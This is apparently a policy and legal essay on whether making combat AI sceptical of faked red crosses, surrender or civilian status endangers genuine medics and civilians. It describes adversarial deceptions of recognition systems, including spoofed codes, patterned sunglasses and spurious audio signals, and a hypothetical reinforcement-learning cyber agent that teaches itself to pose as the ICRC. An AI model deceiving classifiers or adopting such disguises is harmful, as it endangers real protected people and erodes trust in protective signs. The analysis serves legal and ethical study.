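# Whether hardening combat AI against faked protected status weakens the protection of real civilians

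## Protective signals, perfidy and combat AI that can hold fire

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from everyone and everything else, and to spare civilians, medical staff and enemy soldiers who are out of the fight. An attacker in a trench or cockpit, or watching a drone feed, usually cannot establish who a person is, so he relies on what he can see or receive, such as a red cross on a roof, raised hands, a transponder code or a family loading a car. Each of these is a protective signal, a sign that the law forbids an attack on its bearer.

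Enemies have always been able to fake protective signals. Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, and researchers have proposed weapons that automatically hold fire when they detect such a signal. An enemy could exploit these weapons by faking the signal, and this would work more often the more reliably they hold fire. Designers could make a weapon require stronger evidence before it holds fire, but it may then fail to recognise genuine medics, civilians and surrendering soldiers.

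Most of the rules at issue are in the 1977 Additional Protocol (I) to the Geneva Conventions, or AP I, which covers wars between states. The United States and Israel are not among its 175 parties, so their obligations depend heavily on customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

### Emblems, surrender and civilian appearance

The best-known protective signals are the red cross, red crescent and red crystal emblems, each on a white ground. The standard example is a field hospital with a large red cross on its roof. The hospital's immunity comes from IHL, not from the cross. The *Study on the Use of the Emblems* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, calls the emblem "merely the visible manifestation" of that protection. An unmarked hospital has the same legal protection but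 is harder to recognise.

Medics sometimes go unmarked on purpose. After a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff in Afghanistan, Danish forces advised their medical personnel not to show the emblem, according to Emanuela-Chiara Gillard's *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. A weapon designed to spare only those showing the emblem would not have recognised medics who followed this advice as protected. An annex to AP I also provides for light, radio and electronic signals that identify medical units and transports, and a machine can read some of these without a camera.

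A soldier who surrenders gains protection partly by showing that he is surrendering. Article 41 of AP I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat ("out of the fight"). A soldier is hors de combat when he is in the enemy's power, when wounds or sickness leave him unable to defend himself, or when he clearly expresses an intention to surrender. In every case he must refrain from hostile acts and must not try to escape. A rifleman who throws down his weapon and walks forward with his hands up was a lawful target a minute earlier, and would still be one if he had decided to surrender but shown no sign of it. An unconscious man is protected even though he can signal nothing beyond lying still.

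Most people whom IHL protects carry no sign. AP I defines a civilian by exclusion, as anyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories. A farmer on a tractor shows his status only through his clothes, his behaviour and the absence of a visible weapon. He loses his protection while he takes a direct part in the fighting, so a correct identification can become outdated. Under AP I, attackers must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, which helps the farmer, at least in principle. His signal is probably the hardest of all for a recognition system to detect, because it has no fixed pattern. It is also easy to fake, since a fighter may only have to change his shirt.

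### Ruses, improper use and perfidy

IHL permits many kinds of deception. AP I lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. A ruse misleads the enemy without breaking IHL or exploiting the enemy's belief that the law protects someone.

Article 37 defines perfidy as acts that invite an adversary to believe that he is entitled to legal protection or must grant it, "with intent to betray that confidence". It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by such means. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a combatant who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help. Article 37 itself lists feigned surrender, feigned wounds, feigned civilian status and the false use of United Nations or neutral insignia. The United States reads the customary rule as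 covering killing and wounding but not capture, while the ICRC includes capture.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, a legal case study from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, breaks the prohibition into four conditions. The deception must concern a protection that IHL specifically grants; it must invite the enemy's confidence in that protection; the deceiver must intend to betray the confidence; and the enemy must suffer death, injury or capture as a result. One of the study's invented incidents shows how much the first condition excludes. A state hacks its enemy's force-tracking system and swaps the markers for the two armies. Enemy pilots on their way to bomb the advancing troops see what look like their own side, suspend the attack, and leave their comrades on the ground to take heavy casualties. The trick made an attacker hold fire and people died of it, yet it was not perfidy, because IHL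 gives soldiers no protection against fire from their own side. (It may still break a separate ban on using the enemy's insignia.)

Article 38 is easier to breach than the ban on perfidy, because a breach requires no injury and no plan to kill. It bans any improper use of the red cross and related emblems, and any deliberate misuse of other recognised signs such as the flag of truce. A pharmacy that hangs a red cross over its door misuses the emblem, and so does an army that moves ammunition or able-bodied fighters in a marked ambulance. The Chatham House paper adds that hiding or moving weapons under the emblem does not amount to perfidy. This matters for any weapon that spares ambulances, since an enemy could use them as a supply line for weeks without committing perfidy.

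Civilian clothes fall outside Article 38 because they are not a recognised sign, but a soldier who feigns civilian status to kill commits perfidy. However, AP I accepts that in some conflicts fighters cannot distinguish themselves from the population. It does not treat them as perfidious if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while visibly deploying for an attack.

Lawyers have not settled whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. On the traditional reading, confidence and belief are states of a human mind. In another of the CCDCOE incidents, hackers pose as a medical provider to an enemy commander's insulin pump and kill him with an overdose. They deceive only a device, and experts disagree on whether that is enough. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), Dora Velenczei judged the capacity of autonomous AI to be deceived in the legal sense "highly limited,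 if not impossible" on current understandings. Ten months later, in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), she, Samuel White and Jonathan Kwik argued for a functional test. They hold that if a false signal causes a system to suppress an attack, the system has relied on the signal in the way that matters under the rule. Otherwise, they argue, the law would leave the most law-abiding systems open to exploitation, a problem they call the compliance paradox. The functional test better fits the purpose of the ban, which is to keep signals of protection usable whether a person or a machine reads them.

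### Where AI enters

White, Kwik and Velenczei begin with an imagined attack. A surveillance platform detects a convoy on a contested road at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian transponder codes, move as an evacuation would, and have digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. The platform classifies the convoy as medical and recommends against engaging it. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification and withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy, which is in fact made up of unmanned carriers, releases loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), which kill some of the defenders.

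In a chain like this, AI may only advise. According to cep's think-tank paper *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, Ukraine trains targeting models on battlefield data inside Delta, its command-and-control platform, and Israel has used systems named Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Where a human makes the final decision, a fake signal has to deceive the human too. How hard that is depends on what the human sees. An officer who receives only the label "medical convoy" has little to check it against.

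Other designs put software inside the weapon that can call off an attack a human has ordered. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) describes a missile that destroys itself when it detects a protected facility, and drones that either request confirmation from their operator or do not release their payload. Galliott and Scholz, writing in a US Air Force journal, propose "MinAI", short for minimally-just AI, to avert attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and signals of surrender. They consider the objection that combatants will trick it and conclude that the moral case for it stands. An advantage of a system that can only abort attacks is that if it mistakes a real red cross for a fake, the people under the cross are no worse off than they would have been without the software, because a human had already ordered the attack. This does not hold if commanders have grown careless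 because they rely on the system.

That comfort disappears when the system selects its own targets, because no human may have chosen to attack those people. Velenczei cites the legal scholar Boothby's example of a weapon programmed to hold fire for a white flag and an adversary who abuses the flag in order to attack. States have not agreed on a treaty specific to weapons that select their own targets. In November 2026, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate one, which the ICRC (2026) said it regretted.

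A system of this kind needs refusal criteria, whatever its place in the chain. These are the conditions under which it declines or aborts an attack because the target appears protected. Designers have to decide which signals count, what level of confidence to require, and whether the system should then abort, refer the decision to a human or advise against firing. They also have to decide what cancels a refusal, such as a hostile act by apparent medics.

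Software can already detect some protective signals. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists what it should recognise, including protected symbols and locations, basic signs of surrender and potentially people who are hors de combat, and rates these tasks from easy to difficult. In a demonstration of one of the easier tasks, a standard object-detection algorithm picked out the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. But the algorithm was only finding red crosses, and a genuine cross can look the same as a false one. In the convoy scenario, the refusal criteria worked as intended but still failed the defenders, because the enemy could imitate every piece of evidence.

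### Two errors and two meanings of hardening

A system makes an exploited refusal when it holds fire because it has accepted a fake signal as genuine, and a wrongful rejection when it treats a genuine signal as fake. Exploited refusals kill soldiers the system was supposed to help defend, whose army buys the system and can demand changes to it. Wrongful rejections kill medics, people trying to surrender and bystanders, most of whom have no say in how the system works.

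*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a similar pair of errors. In "false belief", a combatant mistakes a fighter for a civilian, perhaps because the fighter wears no uniform, travels with a child or has spoofed an intelligence network. In "disbelief", the combatant identifies a civilian correctly and on good grounds but does not believe it, perhaps because he fears that someone is spoofing him. These errors do not exactly match the two machine errors, because false belief includes mistakes in which nobody faked anything. Disbelief also need not end in a shooting, since a cautious soldier may look for more evidence. Whether a machine would do the same depends on how its designers have it respond after it rejects a signal.

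A system may also fail to detect the red cross because of smoke or a bad camera angle. The result can be just as deadly, but hardening against fakes doesn't cause this error, and a system that accepted protective signals more readily would have missed the emblem too.

Hardening means changing a system so that faked protective signals are less likely to make it hold fire. This can be done in two quite different ways. One is to require more proof from the same evidence. Suppose that the surveillance platform in the convoy scenario combines its evidence into a score and recommends against attack at 70 or more points out of 100. Its designers could raise the threshold to 90 and leave the sensors, the codes and the register as they are. A fake convoy that scores 80 would then fail the test, but so would a real ambulance that scores 80 because shellfire has damaged its transponder or a blocked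 road has forced it off its usual route. At best, the higher threshold leaves the number of wrongful rejections unchanged.

The designers could instead have the system gather better evidence. It might send a drone for a closer look, challenge the convoy by radio, contact the organisation that supposedly sent it, or check for a code that outsiders cannot copy. If the new evidence separates genuine convoys from false ones, the system can mistakenly attack fewer genuine convoys and mistakenly spare fewer false ones. Gathering it takes time and equipment, however, and a unit that expects an attack within minutes may not have enough of either.

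A developer who reports that a system now falls for fewer fakes could have done either of these things. Telling them apart requires a second figure, the share of genuine signals that the system rejects. The question is whether hardening combat AI against faked protected status puts real civilians, medics and surrendering soldiers at greater risk, and how much the answer depends on the kind of hardening and on how often the enemy cheats.

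## How fake protection lowers the protection of the real

A fake ambulance can endanger real ones before anyone changes a recognition system. Suppose fighters hide in a vehicle marked with a red cross, drive up to a checkpoint and kill several soldiers. Word spreads through the unit. A week later, another soldier sees a red cross coming down the road and trusts it less than he once would have. If he fires and the ambulance is genuine, he endangers passengers who had no part in the deception.

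The argument is that when one side successfully fakes protected status and the other suffers for it, the deceived side trusts the signal less, and the next genuine user of that signal loses protection. An army builds the same distrust into software when it requires stronger proof of protected status before its AI refuses to attack, without giving the AI better evidence. This does not always follow, because the deceived side may never discover the trick, or may decide that the signal is still worth honouring.

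### The ICRC's trust argument

The committee that met in Geneva in 1863 and later became the ICRC wanted a sign for medical services that was "simple, identifiable from a distance, known to everyone". A sign like that is also easy to copy, so the red cross has always depended on people choosing not to fake it.

In the introduction to its emblem study, the ICRC writes that misuse "creates confusion and distrust" among the public and especially among the parties to a conflict. This, it says, undermines confidence in Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations and threatens their access to victims and the safety of their staff. Continual misuse also makes it harder for armies' own medical services to reach the people they must treat. The ICRC calls the link between misuse and distrust beyond doubt but gives no figures for it. It also includes misuse "whenever committed", which covers peacetime.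 Peacetime misuse is harder to accept as an explanation of why soldiers fire on ambulances, because a soldier who has seen a red cross over a pharmacy has learned that people use the sign loosely, but no one has used it to try to kill him.

*The emblem that cried wolf* (2010), an article presenting the study, takes its title from the fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him. The comparison is imperfect because the villagers knew who had lied to them. A soldier attacked from one ambulance usually cannot tell which other ambulances the same people control, so he suspects them all.

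The ICRC's account of perfidy also centres on trust. Its study of customary law, as quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, describes the essence of perfidy as "the invitation to obtain and then breach the adversary's confidence". The fullest treatment of Article 37 from ICRC circles is in the *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (1987), edited by Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann. Most of its contributors had been in the ICRC delegation at the treaty negotiations. The Cyber Law Toolkit cites its paragraph 1500 for two elements of the definition, the invitation of confidence and the intent to betray it. In their 2026 Lieber Institute article, White, Kwik and Velenczei cite the same paragraph for the idea that the ban preserves the "functional reliability" of legal signals. That phrase and the extension to AI are their own. The ICRC passages quoted here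 concern emblems and human adversaries.

Ireland made a similar argument during the drafting of AP I, in a statement quoted in *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* (Onishi, 2023). It called perfidy a particularly grave military crime. It also said that many of the rules worked only as far as combatants were willing to apply them, and that this willingness depended on each side trusting the other's honesty.

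Yet the ban states adopted is narrower than this reasoning suggests. The ICRC's 1972 draft would have counted any unlawful betrayal of an enemy's confidence as perfidy. Several states found that too ambiguous. The final text limits perfidy to betraying an enemy's confidence in legal protection, and forbids it only as a means to kill, injure or capture. Sean Watts (2014), in *Law-of-War Perfidy*, argues that such narrowing has left the ban unable to protect good faith between enemies.

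One reason for Article 37's narrower wording, according to Onishi, was to let a soldier save his own life by feigning death or injury. Few people would want to punish him for it. But a patrol that has watched a "corpse" get up and run will be more suspicious of the next man lying still, who may be unconscious. Even if everyone complied with Article 37, some feigning would still endanger people who are really hurt.

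### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei apply the trust argument to machines. In their convoy scenario, the enemy succeeds because the surveillance platform and the weapons system both do what a law-abiding designer would want.

The more faithfully a system honours protected status, the more an enemy gains by faking it. White, Kwik and Velenczei call this the compliance paradox. If the law did not forbid such fakes, they argue, states would have a powerful incentive to "degrade or disregard protective signals in automated systems". A real medical convoy would then encounter a system designed to give less weight to medical codes.

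The source cited for the claim about incentives is a 2016 work by Roff. The parallel with older law comes from Watts, who calls the ban on perfidy an essential support for the law of war as a "medium of exchange between combatants". The paradox is therefore an old worry, applied to a machine instead of a deceived soldier. A tricked soldier may become suspicious without deciding to, but changing how a machine responds is an engineering decision, because somebody has to rewrite its refusal criteria.

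The argument probably gives legality too much weight. An army has reason to harden its systems whenever it expects fakes, lawful or not, and an enemy willing to disguise weapons carriers as ambulances may not care about Article 37. A ban can make fakes rarer, and it lets the deceived side expose and punish the people responsible instead of distrusting every medical convoy. But that requires proof, which White and his co-authors concede will be hard to obtain. A state could say that its learning system learned the trick by itself. Testing that claim would probably require forensic access to the system and knowledge of how its designers built it, which an enemy is unlikely to offer in wartime.

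### Whether deceiving a machine is perfidy

Under the traditional reading, Article 37 does not ban a deception aimed only at software, because software has no beliefs. White, Kwik and Velenczei instead propose a functional test based on whether the false signal caused the system to hold fire.

They add a definition of "AI-to-AI perfidy" meant to keep the test narrow. A system must simulate a protected signal in a way crafted to exploit the other side's recognition software. The simulation must induce that software to comply with the law, for instance by withholding fire, and the deceiver must then exploit this compliance to cause human harm. The convoy meets all these conditions. The intent belongs to the people who designed, deployed or directed the deceiving system, so no machine needs to have it.

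They defend this reading by appealing to the purpose of the ban, which according to the British military manual of 2004 is to "prevent the abuse, and the consequent undermining" of legal protection. This argument is persuasive in the convoy case because the defenders had decided to spare medical transports and had built software to carry out that decision, so whoever deceived the software defeated a human choice to obey the law.

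The test fits less well when the deceiver displays no recognisable signal. An attacker might broadcast a sound that people hear as random noise but that the enemy's classifier identifies as a medical convoy. Or a cyber-agent might spare a network because its traffic data resemble those of a humanitarian organisation, although the data are not a protected sign. White and his co-authors would still treat deliberate exploitation of this kind as perfidy. But whereas a false red cross makes every red cross less credible, the noise exposes a defect in one classifier. Its owner can try to repair the defect without becoming more suspicious of medics. If he instead distrusts every convoy that the classifier labels "medical", real medics lose protection.

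The functional test also leaves a gap. The Cyber Law Toolkit explains that the ban on perfidy does not cover acts that destroy only property, and the definition of AI-to-AI perfidy likewise requires human harm. Suppose the convoy's munitions had destroyed a battery of unmanned guns and hurt nobody. That would not be perfidy on either reading, yet the guns' owners would have had just as much reason to distrust medical codes afterwards. Article 38 would still forbid misuse of the red cross, but it doesn't cover a machine disguised as a civilian lorry. The gap will matter more as armies put more unmanned systems at the front.

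### What changes with machines

White, Kwik and Velenczei think machines are exploitable because they follow their rules consistently, which allows an enemy to probe them and work out what makes them hold fire. They see some force in the argument that machines should resist perfidy better than people do because they feel neither fear nor pity, but think it misidentifies the weakness. A platoon of tired and frightened soldiers is less predictable, which makes it harder to exploit repeatedly but also more dangerous to surrender to.

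Software can also make perfidy more widespread. Human perfidy needs people willing to walk towards the enemy under a false white flag, and their number is limited. Once a deception has worked, software can repeat it across an entire fleet. Target systems that run the same recognition model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a trick that deceives one may deceive them all until someone changes the model. Some fakes no longer need anyone on the battlefield. *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş, 2025) describes how a fabricated video of a unit surrendering, or a simulated medical evacuation, could lead an enemy to lower its guard.

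When gunmen in a false ambulance attack a checkpoint, suspicion is strongest among the soldiers who were there and those who hear about it. If an army responds by raising the threshold for accepting protected status in shared software, a single update can make every system in the fleet less likely to recognize a real ambulance, even in places where nobody has faked anything. The army can at least record the change, measure its effect and reverse it, which is hard to do with the suspicion of frightened soldiers.

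People may also fail to notice machine-to-machine deception. In the noise example, an operator reviewing the recordings might find nothing that looked like a claim to protection. If he concludes that the system malfunctioned, he has no reason to think worse of real medics. But he might instead decide that the system's judgements about protected status are worthless and switch them off. Every genuine bearer of that status would then lose whatever protection the system had given them.

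### Fakes that nobody ordered

People planned all the deceptions described so far. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and the defence-technology professional Adriaan Wiese describe how a fake could arise without anyone planning it. They consider autonomous cyber defence agents, software that detects attacks on a military network and decides how to respond. Designers may train such an agent by reinforcement learning, giving it a goal and letting it discover by trial and error what works.

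Suppose a cyber-defence agent's goal is to minimise successful attacks. It might learn from historical data that attackers target ICRC systems less often than others, or read online that the ICRC's status brings "protection". Cyber defenders already use decoys that imitate other organisations' systems, so the agent may have the means to make a military server look like the ICRC's. If its opponent obeys the law and leaves the server alone, the agent scores better and keeps the disguise, even though no one told it to use one.

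Kwik and Wiese argue that an agent could feasibly use a false ICRC identity as a decoy, but they do not report a case in which this has happened. The agent must be free to choose its decoys, its training must not penalise this one, and enough attackers must respect the ICRC for the disguise to work. The last condition is troubling because the disguise works only while attackers trust the ICRC's sign, and an agent rewarded for the safety of its own network has no reason to consider the harm to the real ICRC when they stop trusting it.

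The law treats this case differently from the convoy. Perfidy requires an intent to betray, and White, Kwik and Velenczei exclude from their definition any behaviour that a learning system discovers without human foresight. The ban on misusing the emblem applies even without intent or a victim. On Kwik and Wiese's initial reading, the state using the agent would be in breach even if its operators did not know what it was doing, and whether the disguise deceived a person or another machine. A defensive agent that posed as an ordinary civilian network would apparently break no rule, although it too would give attackers a reason to doubt real civilian networks. Lawyers also dispute whether a domain name or an internet address counts as a protected indicator. Kwik and Wiese propose that human trainers restrict which identities an agent may imitate, and that protected organisations adopt digital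 signs that are much harder to forge.

### One fake or many

How much deception it takes to ruin a signal is unclear, and writers on perfidy disagree. Watts writes that even a single instance can "permanently compromise the possibility of humanitarian exchange" between enemies. As evidence, he cites harsh punishments for treachery, from summary execution under early military codes to medieval blood feuds over knights killed by deceit. These examples show that betrayal enrages people, but not that one betrayal stops a whole army from honouring a white flag.

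The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, describes perfidy as conduct that would undercut respect for the laws of war if it became widely practised. On this view, a signal of protected status can survive an occasional fake. But Sparrow adds that troops who resume fighting after their enemy has accepted their surrender make that enemy unlikely to respect surrenders in future, and he does not say that they must do it often to have this effect.

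These views are easier to reconcile if one asks who is losing trust in the protected sign. For soldiers whose friends died at the checkpoint, one false ambulance may be enough to make them distrust the next. An army that sees thousands of ambulances a month has little reason to change its general practice because of one, although a vivid incident may lead it to do so anyway. A fleet of machines could respond either way, depending on whether its owners treat the incident as one data point or as a reason for an emergency update.

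Faking protected status can make soldiers more suspicious even when the deception fails. A guard who finds rifles in an ambulance before anyone fires them is unharmed, but he will be readier to shoot when he searches the next one. AP I, as commonly read, prohibits perfidy only when it results in death, injury or capture, so it does not cover the failed attempt. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues for punishing attempts as well, to strengthen deterrence.

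Medics can also lose the benefit of their emblem even when nobody has faked it. Like the Danish forces in Afghanistan, armed forces and medical organisations in certain recent conflicts have left off the emblem because they feared it drew fire, according to Chatham House. An enemy who wants to kill medics trusts the emblem and uses it to find them. A rise in attacks on ambulances is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that fakes have eroded respect for the red cross.

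### Who is to blame for the erosion

The Lieber Code of 1863, one of the earliest attempts to codify the laws of war, condemned the deceptive use of protective flags as an act of infamy. As quoted by Onishi, it added that such an act may be "good cause for refusing to respect such flags". This blames the deceiver and excuses the side that stops respecting the flags. It has some appeal as a judgement about two armies, but it does not account for the next person who relies on a protective flag, who may belong to a different unit or to an aid organisation with no connection to the deceiver.

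The side that fakes protected status starts the process and deserves most of the blame. The deceived side still chooses how much to distrust the signal, and whose signals to distrust. A soldier who misjudges an ambulance the day after an ambush may have had only a few seconds to decide. Designers who raise the threshold for accepting a protective signal have more time, and can estimate how many genuine convoys the new setting would reject. If they do not make that estimate, the enemy's perfidy does little to excuse them.

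States are also partly responsible because they neglect their duty under IHL to supervise the emblem's use. Chatham House found that they have put much more effort into stopping pharmacies and businesses from displaying it than into stopping its misuse in war. The consultations for the ICRC's emblem study did not make clear who was supposed to supervise civilian medical facilities, and turned up no examples of authorities stepping in to end misuse. When nobody on the faker's side enforces the rule, misuse is checked only by the enemy's suspicion.

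The deceived side has its own reasons for restraint. As Sparrow points out, accepting surrender saves lives among the winners too, because the fighting would otherwise continue. Soldiers who believe the enemy will shoot them even if they surrender have little to lose by fighting on, so an army that stops accepting surrender can expect to lose more of its own people. This reason is weaker if machines do most of the army's fighting.

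### Surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners

Sparrow also describes how surrender could lose its credibility even if everyone acted within their rights, an idea he credits to Shane Dunn of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. An autonomous weapon will probably be unable to take prisoners. Suppose one finds a group of soldiers in the open, and they drop their rifles and raise their hands. The weapon recognises the surrender and spares them, but no human troops are close enough to take them into custody. After a reasonable time, Sparrow argues, the soldiers would be entitled to pick up their rifles and rejoin the war.

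Soldiers who know that an autonomous weapon cannot hold them could surrender to it whenever it suited them, since doing so would save their lives and they would give up almost nothing. Some would sincerely have given up fighting and others would be waiting for the weapon to leave, but their gestures would look the same. Sparrow warns that the parties, aware of this possibility, might suspect that every surrender to an autonomous weapon is perfidious, which he says would be disastrous. The weapon's inability to hold anyone is enough to create this suspicion, without an incident like the checkpoint attack.

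The weapon's owners could try to refuse surrender only from soldiers who had abused it before. Sparrow thinks this would be very difficult. Before attacking a unit that was surrendering for a second time, they would have to be extremely confident that its first surrender was feigned and that its intentions had not changed. A unit that feigned surrender once may later run out of ammunition and surrender sincerely. And if the weapon did not record or transmit what happened the first time, its owners might never learn of the deception.

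Sparrow considers the view that surrender is possible only if some unit can accept it and take control of the prisoners. On that view, surrender to an autonomous weapon would probably be impossible, so its designers would not have to teach it to recognise raised hands or worry about feigned surrender. Sparrow replies that this would arguably make the weapon unethical in a wide range of roles, since a soldier who sincerely wanted to stop fighting would have no way to make it spare him.

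## The case for sceptical refusal criteria

A weapon that spares everyone who raises his hands is easy to exploit. Sparrow warns that an autonomous weapon unable to recognise perfidy would be extremely vulnerable to soldiers who surrendered whenever it could hit them and resumed fighting once it had left. They would need no equipment or knowledge of the software, and could repeat the trick whenever the weapon came back.

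This is the simplest argument for sceptical refusal criteria, which require more proof before a system holds fire. Supporters can also argue that scepticism discourages fakes, that commanders will not use a system that is easy to fool, and that an army must protect its own soldiers and the civilians behind them.

### Feigned surrender

An enemy could fake other kinds of protected status besides surrender. In Articles of War's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Jonathan Kwik imagines soldiers wearing patterned sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as ICRC staff, so that they can walk up and destroy or capture it. He also imagines an enemy making a surveillance system detect dozens of non-existent civilians around a military asset, so that attacking it appears likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Such tricks would not require the enemy to have expensive AI of its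 own. An army whose weapons held fire every time they were tricked this way could lose to a much weaker opponent.

A feigned surrender gains the enemy less than it may seem to, because soldiers with their hands up are not shooting. Sparrow makes a similar point about weapons that may attack only troops who are firing. Enemy troops would learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon was near, but a weapon that stops them firing just by loitering overhead is militarily useful. He also thinks a weapon could plausibly recognise perfidy if the soldiers opened fire right after it had broken off its attack. A refusal that lapses when the other side fires removes part of the advantage of faking without requiring the weapon to judge whether a surrender is sincere, though it does nothing about troops who wait until the weapon has left.

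Some signals also put a faker at a greater disadvantage than others. A surrendering tank crew typically reverses the turret, opens the hatches and climbs onto or stands beside the vehicle. Sparrow thinks robots might be able to recognise this, though he admits that recognising it does not solve the problem of perfidy. But a crew standing on its tank needs time to get back to its gun, which gives the robot a chance to react. An infantryman, however, can pick up his rifle in a second, and nobody can fairly ask him to show more than empty hands.

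The main difficulty with scepticism is that rejecting only feigned surrenders requires a weapon to tell real intentions from feigned ones. Sparrow considers this significantly harder than recognising the gesture of surrender. Machine perception has improved greatly since he wrote in 2015, but seeing a man with raised hands more clearly does not reveal what he will do in ten minutes, which he may not know himself. A designer who cannot detect the intention can only raise the weapon's threshold for accepting any surrender, and it will then also reject soldiers who have genuinely surrendered.

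### Making fakes fail

Enemies fake protected status because it works. If it stopped working, they would have little reason to continue, and with fewer false ambulances on the roads, soldiers would have less cause to suspect the real ones. On this argument, scepticism protects the emblem, because an army that honours every red cross encourages further abuse.

The argument applies especially well to learning software. In Kwik and Wiese's Lieber Institute article, a cyber defence agent uses a false ICRC server to deceive attackers. If attackers stopped falling for it, further training should lead the agent to drop the disguise.

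However, attackers could make the disguise useless either by learning to distinguish the false ICRC server from the real one or by attacking everything that looks like the ICRC. The agent would drop the disguise in either case, but the real ICRC would be safer only in the first. Likewise, if an army fires on enough red crosses, the enemy will eventually stop painting them on lorries, but by then the sign will no longer protect anyone.

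Deterrence also takes time, because the enemy has to learn that its fakes fail, while genuine medics face a higher risk of wrongful rejection as soon as the army changes its system. Faking can also remain worthwhile even if it seldom succeeds, because painting a false red cross costs very little.

A sceptical system may give an enemy a new reason to cheat. Kwik points out that an enemy may want the other side to kill civilians, because this often damages that side's legitimacy. Such an enemy could send out a few false ambulances, wait for the other army to raise its threshold for accepting protected status, and then publicise the first attack on a real ambulance. Denying the enemy a reward is therefore a good reason to make systems better at distinguishing fake signals from genuine ones, but not to make them doubt both.

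### Systems that commanders switch off

If a unit loses several soldiers because its weapon refused to fire on a fake ambulance, the commander may withdraw the weapon, disable its refusals or find a way around them. Real medics would then lose the protection those refusals gave them. On this view, a system has to be hard to fool for people to use it.

Kwik opens his article with a fictional case in which AI-powered sentry guns in an occupied town kill dozens of civilians on their way home from market. The victims were all holding toy turtles, which the enemy had covered with a pattern that made the guns mistake them for rifles. The occupying army retires all the guns after a media outcry and discovers the cause only weeks later. Kwik lists the army's loss of trust in its guns among the military benefits of such tricks, because the owner fears a malfunction, doubts that it can still use the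 guns lawfully, and withdraws them from the front.

The scenario makes it plausible that one deception could lead an army to withdraw a whole fleet. But the enemy had tricked these guns into shooting civilians, so withdrawing them made the townspeople safer. If an enemy instead tricked guns into holding fire, the pressure for change would come mainly from the army's own soldiers, who would probably want a weapon that fires more readily.

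How much hardening harms genuine medics depends on the kind of weapon. Software that can only abort strikes ordered by humans protects medics only when commanders switch it on. A hypothetical version might honour 95 of every 100 genuine signals, but be so distrusted that commanders use it for only one strike in five. Out of 100 strikes on genuine bearers of protection, it would stop 19. A hardened version that honours only 70 in 100 but runs on nine strikes in ten would stop 63, so in this invented case the more sceptical version saves more medics.

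This reasoning does not apply to a weapon that selects its own targets, because wider use exposes more people to the risk that it will wrongly reject their protected status. Withdrawing the weapon makes medics safer, unless its replacement is worse.

Operators may also disregard software without deciding to. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 film clips of a person who might be a threat and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated a vision system's, and others had none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on the decisions, whether the footage was clear or blurred.

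In one set of clips, the person held either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the estimated chance of a correct decision in clear footage was 94 per cent with the rifle and 32 per cent with the camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve these figures. The experiment did not include red crosses or raised hands, and the second group, which saw the blurred footage, had only 27 participants. But if operators treat protective labels the same way, a system that only advises will do little for genuine medics however well it recognises them, and fakes aimed at the software will also achieve less.

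### Whose lives a refusal puts at risk

A commander has a duty to protect his soldiers and the civilians behind them. In their Lieber Institute article, White, Kwik and Velenczei give the example of a pilot who broadcasts protected signals to deceive an air defence system during a bombing run. If the system holds fire, the bombs may fall on a city. The civilians there have as strong a claim to protection as the patients in a real medical aircraft, so the argument for sceptical criteria is also about protecting innocent life.

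*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* argues that, in the uncertainty of war, people may act once the evidence reaches a certain threshold and the perceived risk of doing nothing exceeds the risk of acting. The greater the humanitarian risk, the stronger the evidence should be. When an air defence battery detects a suspected bomber a minute from a city, doing nothing is very risky, but firing would kill everyone aboard if the aircraft were a genuine medical flight. An army attacking a distant supply depot can usually try again if its missile wrongly aborts. The duty to protect supports sceptical criteria where a mistaken refusal would expose people to immediate harm, which is a reason to set the criteria separately for each kind of weapon and mission.

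The duty to protect one's own troops also matters less where machines have replaced them. A soldier who shoots a man with raised hands because he fears a hidden grenade is trying to save his own life. A robot has no life to save, although it may be guarding people.

Sparrow describes three standards people might demand of a robot's ability to recognise surrender. It could match what soldiers actually achieve, match what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or come close to perfection. He does not choose between them, but he observes that insisting on the second only means insisting that surrendering soldiers are owed no less when they face a robot than when they face people. A robot more suspicious of surrenders than a conscientious soldier would fail this standard, even if it made fewer mistakes than a frightened or vengeful soldier.

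### The minimally-just weapon

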